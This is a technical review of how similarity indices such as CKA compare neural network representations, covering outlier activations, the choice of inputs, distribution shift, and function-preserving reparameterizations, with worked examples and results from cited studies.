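Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) compared ResNets, image classifiers with residual connections, of many widths and depths in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* The CKA heatmaps of small networks looked like checkerboards. Those of wide or deep networks had a large bright square covering many consecutive layers, which the researchers called the block structure. Narrower networks also developed it when trained on fewer images, so it depended on the network's size relative to its training set.

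The extra layers seemed to do little, and the researchers could delete some layers in the block with almost no loss of accuracy. Layers outside the blocks often resembled the corresponding layers of other networks, but layers inside them did not, even when the networks differed only in their random starting weights.

The first principal component explained most of the variance in these layers. When this share approaches 1 in two layers, CKA approaches the squared cosine between their first components, and the other components have almost no effect. The block therefore reflected a component that many layers passed on. Removing that component from the activations before computing CKA nearly eliminated the block.

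*On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) found that most images had small values on the component, but a few similar-looking images had values orders of magnitude larger than the median. These few had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another trained from a different random start, which explains why the blocks didn't match between networks. Plain blue images activated the first network even more strongly than the photographs did, but plain white images did not.

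Leaving out the 10% of images with the largest values made the block disappear in all three networks examined. In one of them, leaving out 1% was enough. The original heatmap correctly showed that the layers separated a minority of images from the rest in the same way, but it contained little information about how the layers represented the other 90%.

Both studies used debiased CKA, so debiasing didn't prevent the problem. It does help with a single outlier, because the centring in the unbiased HSIC estimator exactly cancels the outlier's distance if it is equally far from all the other inputs. But the dominant images came in groups, and even two outliers in the same place bring the problem back, because their similarity to each other is an off-diagonal entry, which the estimator does not set to zero.

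Nguyen and colleagues removed the block without reducing accuracy by penalising the first component during training whenever it explained more than 20% of the variance. However, their networks were large and trained on small datasets, and they caution that the findings may not carry over to language models.

### Outlier dimensions and massive activations

Language models have two kinds of extreme values that are easy to confuse. An outlier dimension is a coordinate that is large for most tokens, while a massive activation is an enormous value at one coordinate of one token.

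*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) measured how much each coordinate contributed to the average cosine between random tokens. In four early transformers, between one and five coordinates dominated. In two layers of XLNet, a single coordinate out of 768 contributed more than 99% of the average. The paper also recomputed the cosines without the top coordinate to see whether the same pairs of tokens still looked similar. In XLNet's last layer, the new cosines explained only 3% of the variance in the original ones.

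This second test matters because an outlier dimension can affect cosine in two ways. If it is large and nearly constant, it adds to the shared offset, and subtracting the mean removes that offset. If it averages zero but varies widely, it may leave the average cosine low while determining which pairs look similar, and subtracting the mean does not correct this.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines an activation as massive if it is above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median. On a short text, LLaMA2-7B had at most four massive activations among the roughly 40,000 activations at a layer. The largest was about 2,600, while the median was 0.2. The massive activations appeared suddenly at layer 2, stayed almost constant until layer 30, and were always in the same two coordinates. They occurred on the first token and on the first full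 stop or line break. Some other models had them only on the first token, while others also had them on common words such as "and" and "of". Sun, Chen and colleagues also checked the outlier dimensions in two LLaMA2 models, and none of them had massive activations.

Later work has found the same pattern in newer models and traced how it arises. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that one coordinate of the input to a particular MLP controls whether a token develops massive activations, and that this coordinate's position is fixed for each model. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the affected token's activation vector then stays nearly the same across layers and inputs.

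The effect on a whole matrix of tokens can be extreme. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, studied models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters. In the six whose layers they plotted, the length of the first token's activation vector rose by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 within the early layers. They prove that, before centring, the largest direction's share of the total squared length is at least

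M/(M + R)

where M is the first token's squared length and R is the sum of the other tokens' squared lengths. With 511 other tokens of equal length, a first token 100 times as long gives a share of at least 95%. If it is 1,000 times as long, the share is at least 99.9%. In LLaMA3 8B, removing the first MLP's contribution to the first token prevented the effect, which supports the causal explanation.

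### How they raise and lower scores

If each row of X is one token and the sample includes many first tokens, most of the variance in the middle layers separates first tokens from the others. Any two such layers score close to 1, even if the models represent the remaining tokens differently.

Large coordinates can also raise scores between models. *LastOPD* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared two Qwen3 models that scored 24.5% and 82.9% on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems. CKA between their middle layers reached 0.99. In these and three other models, the largest coordinate's average magnitude was 32 to 83 times that of the median coordinate. This average covers all tokens, so it doesn't distinguish outlier dimensions from massive activations.

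The researchers also mapped the smaller model's activations into the larger one's space, where their cosine with the larger model's activations was 0.88. It fell to 0.29 after they removed the largest 1% of coordinates. With these coordinates removed, the layers that CKA matched best were also closer to the same relative depth.

When layers of the same model are compared, the effect of a large coordinate depends on how many tokens have it. In *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the cosine between a token's activations at different layers of LLaDA-8B was extremely high, even for layers more than 15 apart. Setting one coordinate to zero removed much of this similarity. Doing the same in Llama-3.1-8B hardly changed the results, perhaps because its most extreme values occur on only a few tokens. *OrthoRank* (2025) found that in several Llama models, the first token's activations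 stayed similar even between distant layers, while those of the other tokens it plotted became less similar.

Scores fall when the two representations have different outliers. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* compares the middle layers of Qwen2-0.5B and FLAN-T5, before and after training:

| Index | Untrained models | Trained models |
| --- | --- | --- |
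| CKA | 0.81–0.82 | 0.013–0.015 |
| Procrustes | 0.95 | 0.11–0.12 |
| Neighbour overlap | 0.05–0.06 | 0.18–0.30 |

CKA suggests that training destroyed almost all the similarity. The paper attributes this to a few very large coordinates in the trained models, but the small number of inputs probably explains why CKA was high before training. The study used 24 pairs of words, so at most 48 inputs. If each untrained model had an effective dimension of about 200, chance alone would give a CKA of 0.81. If one direction dominated each trained model, the chance score would be only about 0.02. The fall could therefore come entirely from the change in effective dimension, with no real similarity before or after training. Neighbour overlap, whose chance score doesn't depend on width, rose with training.

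### What each remedy discards

| Remedy | Works against | Discards | Fails when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dropping the first token | Massive activations on that token | One row per text | Later tokens have them too |
| Standardising each coordinate | Outlier dimensions | Differences in scale between coordinates | The axes of two models don't correspond |
| Removing top principal components | Dominant directions | The largest variation, whatever it represents | It is unclear how many to remove |
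| Rank-based or neighbour indices | Outlying inputs, uneven spacing | How far apart inputs are | A large coordinate decides the ranking |

Dropping the first token loses the least information. In a model with causal attention, the first token can't receive information from later ones, so if every text begins with the same special marker, its activation is identical for every text. However, *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found later tokens whose activations come to point in the same direction as the first token's, in one example at layer 22 of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (2025) found such tokens at positions 20 and 21 in a speech recognition model. Checking the length of every row and dropping any that are far longer than the median is therefore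 safer. With images, this would mean dropping real data, as in the block-structure experiment, so the number of dropped inputs should appear next to the score.

Standardising means subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In Timkey and van Schijndel's tests, this brought cosine closer to human judgements of word similarity. It also limits massive activations, since one huge value among 512 tokens becomes at most about 23. But a coordinate containing only faint noise then counts as much as any other. CKA also loses its invariance to rotation, because standardising a representation and a rotated copy of it generally gives different distances. Standardising is therefore better suited to comparing runs of one model, using the clean run's means and standard deviations for both runs.

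Removing principal components keeps a score invariant to rotation, but it may remove the main thing the representations share. For [3a, b] and [3a, c], removing the shared component 3a lowers CKA from 0.988 to 0. Researchers who use removal only as a check don't have to decide whether the score before or after it is correct. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) compares language models with brain recordings and removes the leading components before RSA to test whether a few directions account for the similarity.

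Comparing ranks or neighbours protects against outlying inputs, because moving one input far away changes its own neighbour list but hardly affects the others. It protects less against outlier dimensions, since the distances still include every coordinate. If one coordinate has a standard deviation of 20 and a hundred others each have a standard deviation of 1, the large one contributes 80% of the average squared distance and largely determines which inputs are neighbours. Standardising the coordinates first would help, but it has the drawbacks described above.

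Large activations can also overflow low-precision number formats. The 16-bit format that many models use can't represent numbers above about 65,500, and *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) notes that some activations in Gemma-3 exceed this limit. Any activation of 256 or more exceeds it when squared, so it's best to convert activations to 32-bit numbers before computing a cosine or a Gram matrix.

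None of these remedies shows that the discarded values are unimportant to the model. When Timkey and van Schijndel set single coordinates to zero, the ones that dominated cosine did not have a correspondingly large effect on predictions. But *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) finds that outlier dimensions in the last layer help models predict frequent words. When Sun and colleagues set the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B to zero at layer 2, average accuracy on five tasks fell from 69% to 37%, while setting them to their usual values left it unchanged. LLaMA2-7B's accuracy therefore depends on these activations, but they are nearly the same for every input, so leaving them out of a comparison of how inputs differ loses very little.

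## How the choice of inputs and distribution shift change the score

Leaving out a tenth of the images, which were outliers, was enough to remove the bright blocks from the CKA heatmaps of large image networks. Even without such outliers, a similarity score applies only to the inputs used to compute it, and the same two networks can score very differently on another set. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) states formally that a CKA score from a finite set of inputs measures similarity only on those inputs, unless the set is rich enough to determine the representations over the whole task.

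### Three questions under distribution shift

Distribution shift means that a model receives a different kind of input from before, such as blurred photographs instead of sharp ones. Let A and B be the activation matrices of two models on the original inputs, and A′ and B′ their activation matrices on shifted versions of the same inputs. People often confuse three questions:

- How far do one model's activations move? This compares A with A′, or B with B′.
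- Do the models agree on the original inputs? This compares A with B.
- Do they still agree on the shifted inputs? This compares A′ with B′.

Almost any combination of answers is possible. The table gives linear CKA for three cases, using the features a, b and c from the earlier four-input example.

| Model A | Model B | A and A′ | B and B′ | A and B | A′ and B′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
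| [a, b] becomes [a, c] | [a, b] becomes [a, c] | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| [a, b] stays the same | [a, b] becomes [a, c] | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| [a, b] stays the same | [a, c] becomes [a, b] | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the top row, the shift changes both models a lot, but they still agree perfectly. In the bottom row, the shift makes them more alike.

The scores do constrain each other, because the arccosine of CKA obeys the triangle inequality. The angle between A′ and B′ is at most the sum of the angles between A′ and A, A and B, and B and B′. If each of those three pairs has a CKA of 0.95, each angle is 18.2°, so the angle between A′ and B′ could be as large as 54.6°, a CKA of 0.58. Three high scores therefore don't guarantee that the models agree on the shifted inputs, and it's better to measure the CKA between A′ and B′ directly.

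### Why the rows must match

Comparing A with A′ requires row i of A′ to come from a shifted version of the input that produced row i of A. Corrupted copies of a test set meet this condition, but a set of photographs and an unrelated set of sketches do not, even if both have 1,000 images and the same model processes both.

CKA would still give a score for the photographs and sketches, but the score would depend on the arbitrary order of the rows. Averaged over all possible orders, it would equal the chance score for unrelated representations. Two random halves of one set of photographs would also score at chance on average, although there is no shift between them. Sorting both sets by class would raise the score by pairing images of the same class, but the pairing within each class would still be arbitrary.

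Other methods work without pairs. Since both sets pass through the same model, the columns match, and we can compare the two covariance matrices, as Belrose and colleagues did for different layers. We can also train a classifier to tell the two sets apart and measure their overlap by its error on held-out examples. To compare two models under shift, we can compute CKA between them on the photographs and again on the sketches. Each score uses matched rows, so the photographs and sketches don't need to correspond.

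### Similarity that comes from the inputs

Two networks can have similar representations just because they received the same inputs. Almost any early layer, even one with random weights, will give similar activations to two images with nearly the same pixels. Random filters roughly preserve the distances between inputs, so two unrelated random layers can have similar representations.

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this with the first layer of ResNet-18 in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*. They made two random networks by adding separate Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every weight of a trained network. They compared this pair with a more closely related pair, a network trained on ImageNet and a version of it fine-tuned on CIFAR-10.

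| Pair of networks | CKA | CKA after removing input similarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two random networks | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Pretrained and fine-tuned | 0.95 | 0.72 |

Plain CKA is higher for the random pair, and the correction reverses the order. The demonstration used only 20 images, and a sample that small can inflate CKA on its own, so the exact values matter less than the reversal.

The correction, called deconfounded CKA, has four steps:

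1. Compute the Gram matrix K₀ of the raw inputs, and the Gram matrices K₁ and K₂ of the two representations.
2. Regress each representation's Gram matrix on K₀. For K₁, the coefficient α is the sum of the products of matching entries in K₀ and K₁, divided by the sum of the squared entries of K₀.
3. Subtract αK₀ from K₁, and do the same for K₂ with its own coefficient.
4. Set any negative eigenvalues of the results to zero, since a Gram matrix can't have them, rescale, and compute CKA as usual.

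The result is still invariant to rotation and uniform scaling. Computing it took Cui and colleagues only about 0.4 seconds more per layer for two multilingual language models and 3,000 sentences.

The more serious problem is that the subtraction also removes input structure that the networks use. Suppose the inputs consist of two uncorrelated features, a and b, of equal size. One network represents them as [a, b, 0.3c] and another as [a, b, 0.3d], where c and d are new features, uncorrelated with each other and with a and b. Plain CKA is 0.996. Regression removes a and b, leaving only c in one network and d in the other, so deconfounded CKA is 0. If the task depends on a, both networks have kept the relevant feature, but the corrected score is the lowest possible. If both networks passed their inputs on unchanged, the subtraction would leave nothing to compare and the score would be undefined.

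Plain CKA measures whether two networks end up with the same representational geometry, including any geometry inherited from their inputs. Deconfounded CKA measures whether the networks change the geometry of their inputs in the same way, so neither index can replace the other.

In one test of the correction, Cui and colleagues checked whether each index could distinguish 50 pairs of trained networks from pairs of random ones. Averaged over eight blocks of layers, plain CKA identified 24% of the trained pairs and deconfounded CKA identified 50%. When the random networks had shuffled weights instead of added noise, plain CKA identified 41% and deconfounded CKA 51%. Nearly all the successes were in the first four blocks, which makes sense for a correction based on pixels, since deeper layers depend less directly on them.

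The correction helped most with language models. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a multilingual model on English, Spanish, Polish or Russian sentences and compared each version with the original. They expected the model to change more when the new data differed more from English. The rank correlation between the similarity of the languages and the similarity of the models rose from −0.36 with plain CKA to 0.92 with the correction. For image models fine-tuned on four styles of picture, it rose only from 0.80 to 0.90. Each result depends on the order of just four languages or styles, so these high correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. In another test, which used similarity to predict differences in accuracy on corrupted images, the correlation barely changed, from 0.139 to 0.145.

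Regressing out the previous layer instead of the pixels helped in deeper blocks. But Cui and colleagues point out that this discards information from all earlier layers, and they leave the best choice open.

### Coarse classes and fine detail

Even after pixel similarity is removed, the classes in the inputs can still raise the similarity score. Any competent classifier represents photographs of dogs and cars as two separate groups. When the inputs cover many classes, two networks can score as similar because they form the same groups, even if their representations differ in other ways.

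To see how much, let ten equally common classes have evenly spaced averages, and let two networks agree perfectly on those averages. Within each class, the networks arrange the images in unrelated ways. If half the variance lies between classes, and the variation within classes is spread evenly over 90 other directions, CKA is

(0.5²/9) / (0.5²/9 + 0.5²/90) = 0.91

apart from chance correlations. The 9 is the effective dimension of ten evenly spaced averages. On images from a single class, the same two networks would have a CKA of zero.

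In a challenge at the ICLR 2026 conference, the Re-Align workshop (2026) asked one group of entrants to find the 1,000 images on which a fixed set of about 140 vision models disagreed most. Entrants could choose from the ImageNet validation images and from ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions. The score was 1 minus the average CKA over all pairs of models.

The winning entry, *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction*, used only dogs and their wild relatives. It scored 0.554, which corresponds to an average CKA of 0.446. *Dogs aren't Cars* (2026), the workshop paper about this work, argues that CKA mixes agreement about categories with agreement about individual inputs, and that agreement about categories dominates whenever the inputs cover many categories.

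The algebra supports that argument, but the low CKA score doesn't isolate the effect of restricting the images to dogs, because the entrants also searched 6,250 images for the 1,000 on which 25 test models disagreed most. Another entry, *Self-Supervised Divergent Embeddings (SSDE) for Divergence-Driven Stimulus Selection* (2026), mixed 700 ObjectNet images with 300 from ImageNet and scored 0.545 without restricting them to one category. The dog images also came from 125 ImageNet classes, mostly breeds, so they still contained some class structure. A fairer test would compare random dog images with an equal number of random images from all classes.

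Agreement that dogs differ from cars is genuine alignment, so the winning entry goes too far in recommending that CKA use only inputs from one broad category. We can measure agreement both between and within classes on the same images by computing CKA twice, once as usual and once after subtracting each class's average from its members. In the ten-class example, the two scores would be 0.91 and 0. Using the same images for both scores also avoids comparing two sets that may differ in other ways.

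*Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames* (2022) computes CKA on slightly altered versions of individual images. Earlier work, which computed CKA across different images, had found that layers resemble one another more in vision transformers than in ResNets. On the altered images, layers differed more in the vision transformer than in the ResNet. The choice of inputs therefore changed which architecture had more uniform layers.

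### Whether rankings carry over to other datasets

The ranking of model pairs by similarity might stay the same even if the scores change with the inputs. In *Wild Comparisons* (2024), Brown, Shapiro and colleagues found that scores changed when they used unfamiliar inputs or inputs from a single class, but that relative similarities changed little for reasonable datasets.

In a larger study, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2025) tested this by computing linear CKA for all 2,016 pairs of 64 vision models on each of 23 image datasets. They then took two datasets at a time and correlated their scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that the relative similarities on one dataset perfectly predict those on the other, even if all the scores are higher or lower on one of them.

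The average correlation was 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124 across pairs of datasets. On average, the scores on one dataset therefore account for a little under 60% of the variance in the scores on another. Scores varied least between datasets for pairs of models with very high or very low average similarity, and most for pairs in the middle. Medical images and a dataset of aircraft types gave rankings that differed from almost all the others.

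The training objective affected how consistent similarities were across datasets more than architecture or model size did. Similarities were most consistent among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, for example by matching different views of the same image. They were least consistent between supervised classifiers and models trained to match images with captions. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that labels and captions tie representations to particular categories, and that this has less effect on datasets without those categories.

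The difference in consistency has other possible explanations. Every model trained on the largest datasets used captions, and every model trained on ImageNet-21k, an extended version of ImageNet, was supervised, so the effects of objective and training data are hard to separate. The researchers also took activations from different kinds of layers in the three groups. Part of the difference could also come from the spread of the scores, because correlations tend to be higher when scores cover a wider range. The self-supervised models had very different training tasks, while the caption models were all fairly similar.

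A correlation of 0.756 also leaves room for reversals. *Architecture-Homogeneous Model Selection for Representational Alignment*, an entry in the other half of the Re-Align challenge, searched for 20 models with the highest average CKA. It used two public datasets to choose the models, and the organisers then scored each set on hidden images:

| Set of 20 models | Imagenette (10 distinct classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Hidden images |
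| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed architectures, chosen on Imagenette | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Vision transformers only | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| CNNs and hybrids, mostly with blurring | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

On Imagenette, the mixed set scored 0.20 higher than the vision transformers, but on the hidden images it scored slightly lower. The entrants attribute the reversal to Imagenette's easy classes, on which different architectures agree. Selection probably contributed too, because a set chosen for its high score on one dataset will usually score lower on another. Checking the chosen set on images from a separate dataset would reveal such a drop.

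Conclusions about groups of models can also fail to carry over from one dataset to another. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, studied adversarially trained classifiers, which learn from images altered to fool them. On ImageNet, more robust networks had more similar representations on four indices. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only the neighbour-based index showed a significant trend. Each network was tested on images from the dataset it was trained on, so these results can't separate the effect of the inputs from that of training. Kornblith and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100, using images from both datasets. The two groups had similar representations on either dataset, and both differed from untrained networks.

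### Inputs that one model cannot tell apart

In ordinary images, many features occur together. Jones, in *a better index of similarity*, gives the example of one network with a unit that detects cat ears and another with a unit that detects cat tails. Most photographs with ears also contain tails, so the two units are highly correlated. If the correlation is 0.95, the CKA between the two units is 0.95², or about 0.90, even though they detect different features.

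We can separate the features by constructing new images. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, start with a real image x and a reference network m₁. They then search for an image x′ that satisfies

‖m₁(x′) − m₁(x)‖ / ‖m₁(x)‖ ≤ δ

for a small δ. The search starts from random pixels and adjusts them by gradient descent until m₁ gives x′ nearly the same activations as x. The reference network can then hardly tell the two images apart, but features that it ignores may differ completely. For the ear network, x′ would keep the ears, while the tail could be missing.

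Nanda and colleagues pass the original and constructed images through a second network, m₂, and compute CKA between its two sets of activations. Each constructed image has its own original, so the rows of the two sets match. If m₂ is insensitive to the same differences between images as m₁, the score is close to 1. The table shows results for pairs of ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Each pair has two scores on constructed images because either network can be the reference.

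| Pair of networks | CKA between networks, original images | CKA within one network, original and constructed images | The same, worst-case images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both with ordinary training | 0.967 | 0.605 and 0.562 | 0.085 and 0.064 |
| Both with adversarial training | 0.937 | 0.934 and 0.939 | 0.096 and 0.078 |
| One of each | 0.536 | 0.405 and 0.509 | 0.054 and 0.070 |

The two ordinary networks differed only in their random starting weights and were almost identical on real images. But many changes to an image that barely affected one network's representation altered the other's substantially. On these constructed images, the ordinary networks gave the same label only 52% or 35% of the time, depending on which was the reference, compared with about 90% for the adversarially trained pair.

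CKA can fall this sharply because a score on natural images depends only on how those images vary. If every natural image with ears also has a tail, two networks can respond very differently to a missing tail without affecting the score. The search produces combinations that natural images lack, such as ears without a tail.

For the worst-case images, the search also pushes m₂'s activations for x and x′ as far apart as possible. With these images, even the adversarially trained pair scored below 0.10. The score therefore depends as much on how we choose among the images that m₁ can't distinguish as on which networks we compare.

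Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*, used a similar method but started each search from a real image of a different class, then computed CKA between the two networks on the constructed images. Nine ImageNet architectures averaged a CKA of 0.67 on ordinary images and much less on the constructed ones. More robust networks were more similar, and Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich found the same trend on all three of their datasets, including the two where it was mostly absent for ordinary images.

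Jones describes his group's measure as the same as Nanda and colleagues', but the two can give different scores. Nanda and colleagues compare one network with itself on two sets of images, which measures how far its representation moves. Jones and colleagues compare two networks on one set, which measures how well they agree after a shift. For the ordinary pair above, when the movement score is 0.605, the triangle inequality allows an agreement score anywhere from about 0.38 to 0.79.

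Constructed images are also unlike anything the networks normally receive, especially when the search starts from random pixels. A low score on them shows that two networks rely on different features, which matters if someone might exploit the difference or the inputs may change. It doesn't show that the networks differ on ordinary photographs. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) trains the connecting map in model stitching on constructed images, which ties the comparison more closely to the networks' outputs.

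### Choosing and reporting the inputs

The inputs should come from the population that the conclusion is about. To claim that two language models process code alike, we need to compare them on code. On a mixture of code and news articles, the score would mostly reflect whether both models distinguish code from news. Prompts built from a few templates cause the same problem, because prompts that share a template form a group, just as code and news do.

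It also helps to compute CKA between the raw inputs and each network's representation. If both scores are high, the networks may resemble each other only because they resemble the inputs. An untrained network with the same architecture is another useful baseline because it shows how much similarity arises without learning. Reporting these scores next to plain CKA is safer than reporting deconfounded CKA alone, since readers can then see how much similarity the correction might remove.

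A score is hard to reproduce without the name of the dataset, the number of inputs, the mix of classes or topics, and any preprocessing, such as resizing. For language models, we also need to know which tokens the rows come from. Under distribution shift, we need to know whether the shifted inputs are altered copies of the originals or a separate collection, because only altered copies can be paired with the originals to compare one model's representations of the two.

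The comparison should use several input sets of equal size, because the chance score varies with the number of inputs and that variation could be mistaken for an effect of which inputs were chosen. Ciernik and colleagues found that 10,000 varied images were enough to estimate linear CKA accurately for a dataset as large as ImageNet. A good minimum would be a broad set, a single category from it and a shifted set, with every pair of models scored on each. If the ranking of the pairs changes between sets, any claim about which models are most alike should name the inputs it holds for.

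## What a score implies about function

Even with enough well-chosen inputs, a similarity score compares activations, not outputs. Some researchers still read a low score as a sign that two networks work differently, which assumes that networks with the same function have similar representations. Others read a high score as a sign that two networks do the same thing, which assumes that similar representations produce the same function. Both assumptions can fail, for different reasons.

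### Same outputs, dissimilar representations

A ReLU unit passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. If we multiply the unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive factor t, its activation becomes t times as large on every input. Dividing its outgoing weights by t cancels this exactly, so the network computes the same function as before. For a layer of p uncorrelated units with equal variance, the linear CKA between the original and the altered layer is

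CKA = (p − 1 + t²) / √(p(p − 1 + t⁴))

With 100 units, CKA falls as follows:

| Factor t | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | Very large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CKA | 1 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

As t grows, one unit accounts for nearly all the variance, and CKA approaches 1/√p. CCA would stay at 1 throughout, because the change is an invertible linear map. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) tests similarity indices on such pairs because we know that the two networks compute the same function.

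With any activation function, we can replace a unit with M copies of itself and leave the network's output unchanged by giving each copy 1/M of the original outgoing weights. *Contravariance Theory* applies this to a layer with two uncorrelated features of equal variance. One network has M copies of the first feature and one of the second, and the other network has the reverse. Their CKA is 2M/(M² + 1), which is 0.20 for ten copies and 0.02 for a hundred.

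Some function-preserving changes are used in practice. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) notes that QuaRot and SpinQuant, two methods for running language models at low numerical precision, rotate the residual stream and adjust the neighbouring weights to match. These rotations do not affect CKA, but they change the direct cosine similarity between the original and rotated models' representations.

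*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the ways to change the representation in a network with one hidden layer without changing its output. Each change rescales features, duplicates them, or adds new ones whose effects on the output cancel. The simplest addition is a unit whose outgoing weights are zero.

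A wider layer has more room to change its representation while the network still computes the same function. Theiss and colleagues use RSA to compare a network's Gram matrix with a fixed reference, and study the range of scores possible for networks that compute the same function. The range widens with the number of units until it reaches limits that don't depend on the function. When each input has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, which is typical for images, scores arbitrarily close to 1 and −1 are possible against any reference. But for 1,000 inputs, the theorem guarantees this only with about 500,000 extra units, so it doesn't show that an ordinary layer has this much freedom.

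Dissimilar solutions can also arise without any deliberate change. Theiss and colleagues trained two-unit ReLU networks on XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two binary values is 1. Gradient descent found six solutions in two families, and the Gram matrices of one family were nearly uncorrelated with those of the other. The two families agree on the four training inputs but compute different functions elsewhere.

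### Which solutions fix the representation

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) use a two-layer linear network, which is simple enough to solve exactly, to work out completely how representation relates to function in that case. The network's hidden activation is W₁x and its output is W₂W₁x. The second layer can undo any invertible linear map of the hidden activations, so the representation can change while the function stays the same.

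The researchers distinguish four types of solution, all with the lowest possible training error. H is the matrix of hidden activations on the training inputs.

| Type of solution | What else it minimises | Hidden representation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General | Nothing | Nearly arbitrary |
| Least-squares | ‖W₂W₁‖² | Nearly arbitrary |
| Minimum representation norm | ‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Fixed up to rotation |
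| Minimum weight norm | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Fixed up to rotation |

"Nearly arbitrary" means that the hidden layer must keep the information required for the task but can otherwise arrange the inputs in almost any way. In a task about items in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues picked a solution whose hidden activations form the shape of an elephant. For each of the two minimum-norm types, the training data completely determine the Gram matrix, so two solutions of the same type have a CKA of 1. The two types generally have different Gram matrices, so two minimum-norm networks with the same function can still score below 1.

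Robustness to noise in the weights could push a network towards a minimum-norm solution, because this noise affects each layer separately, and the error it adds depends on how the network divides the product W₂W₁ between its layers. Robustness to noise in the inputs does not have this effect, because input noise reaches the output through the product itself. The expected error it adds is proportional to ‖W₂W₁‖², however the product is divided.

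Two networks can compute the same function but differ in how much noise in their weights affects the output. For example, a network with one hidden unit can output 4x with weights (2, 2) or (4, 1). Both networks amplify input noise fourfold. If we instead add independent noise of variance σ² to each weight, the output for x = 1 has a variance of about (w₁² + w₂²)σ², which is 8σ² for the balanced weights and 17σ² for the unbalanced ones. With many units, the expected damage from weight noise depends on ‖H‖² and ‖W₂‖², if we scale the noise in each layer suitably. Minimising their sum determines H and W₂ up to a rotation, which changes neither term.

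Braun and colleagues also prove that good performance on new data doesn't determine the representation in these linear networks. Two such networks can therefore have the same test accuracy and the same robustness to noisy inputs but very different Gram matrices.

The hidden activations of nonlinear networks can also change without changing the networks' predictions. The researchers trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on the MNIST handwritten digits. They then changed its weights until the hidden activations of 1,024 training images looked like a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted label of any training image. In separate tests, they rescaled units, duplicated them or added unused ones without changing the function. These changes made the networks more sensitive to weight noise but not to input noise, as in the linear case. Duplication did the least harm, because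 noise partly averages out across copies.

These experiments show which representations a function permits, not which ones training usually finds. Before the alteration, the MNIST network had a representation organised by digit. Theiss and colleagues also show that, under certain conditions, minimising the sum of squared weights singles out one Gram matrix for a nonlinear network, whatever its width. Each feature then counts in proportion to its contribution to the function. For our rescaled ReLU unit, the relevant part of the sum is

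t²‖w‖² + ‖a‖²/t²

where w contains the original incoming weights and bias, and a the outgoing weights. The sum is smallest when the rescaled incoming and outgoing weights have equal length. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights during training, pushes networks in this direction, so extreme rescaling should be rare in networks trained with it. I would expect smaller imbalances to survive, since training rarely reaches the exact minimum.

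### When a hard task forces alignment

*Contravariance Theory* argues that function constrains representation when the task is hard enough. It formalises the contravariance principle, an earlier idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions for a network of a given size, so any two solutions are more likely to be alike.

The first theorem states that if an affine map takes one network's representation to another's at two adjacent layers, then every unit used for the task in one network has a counterpart in the other, up to rescaling. A ReLU unit counts as used if its input crosses zero somewhere in the task's data and its outgoing weights are not all zero. The proof relies on the bend that each such unit puts in the next layer's activations where its input crosses zero. An affine map can't remove a bend, so the bends in the two networks must coincide. The share of units with a counterpart is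 at least m/d, where d is the layer's width and m is the fewest used units with which any network of that architecture can solve the task equally well.

A second theorem works backward from the last layer. If the last layers of two networks match up to an affine map and no layer contains redundant units, the layer before must match unit by unit, and so must the one before that. The paper calls this zippering. It can fail for a vanishing share of possible weight settings, but nobody has shown that training avoids them. The version for approximate matches is also weaker, because errors can grow at each step back. If the error could double at each layer, ten layers could multiply the squared error by about a million. The paper doesn't calculate the actual growth rates.

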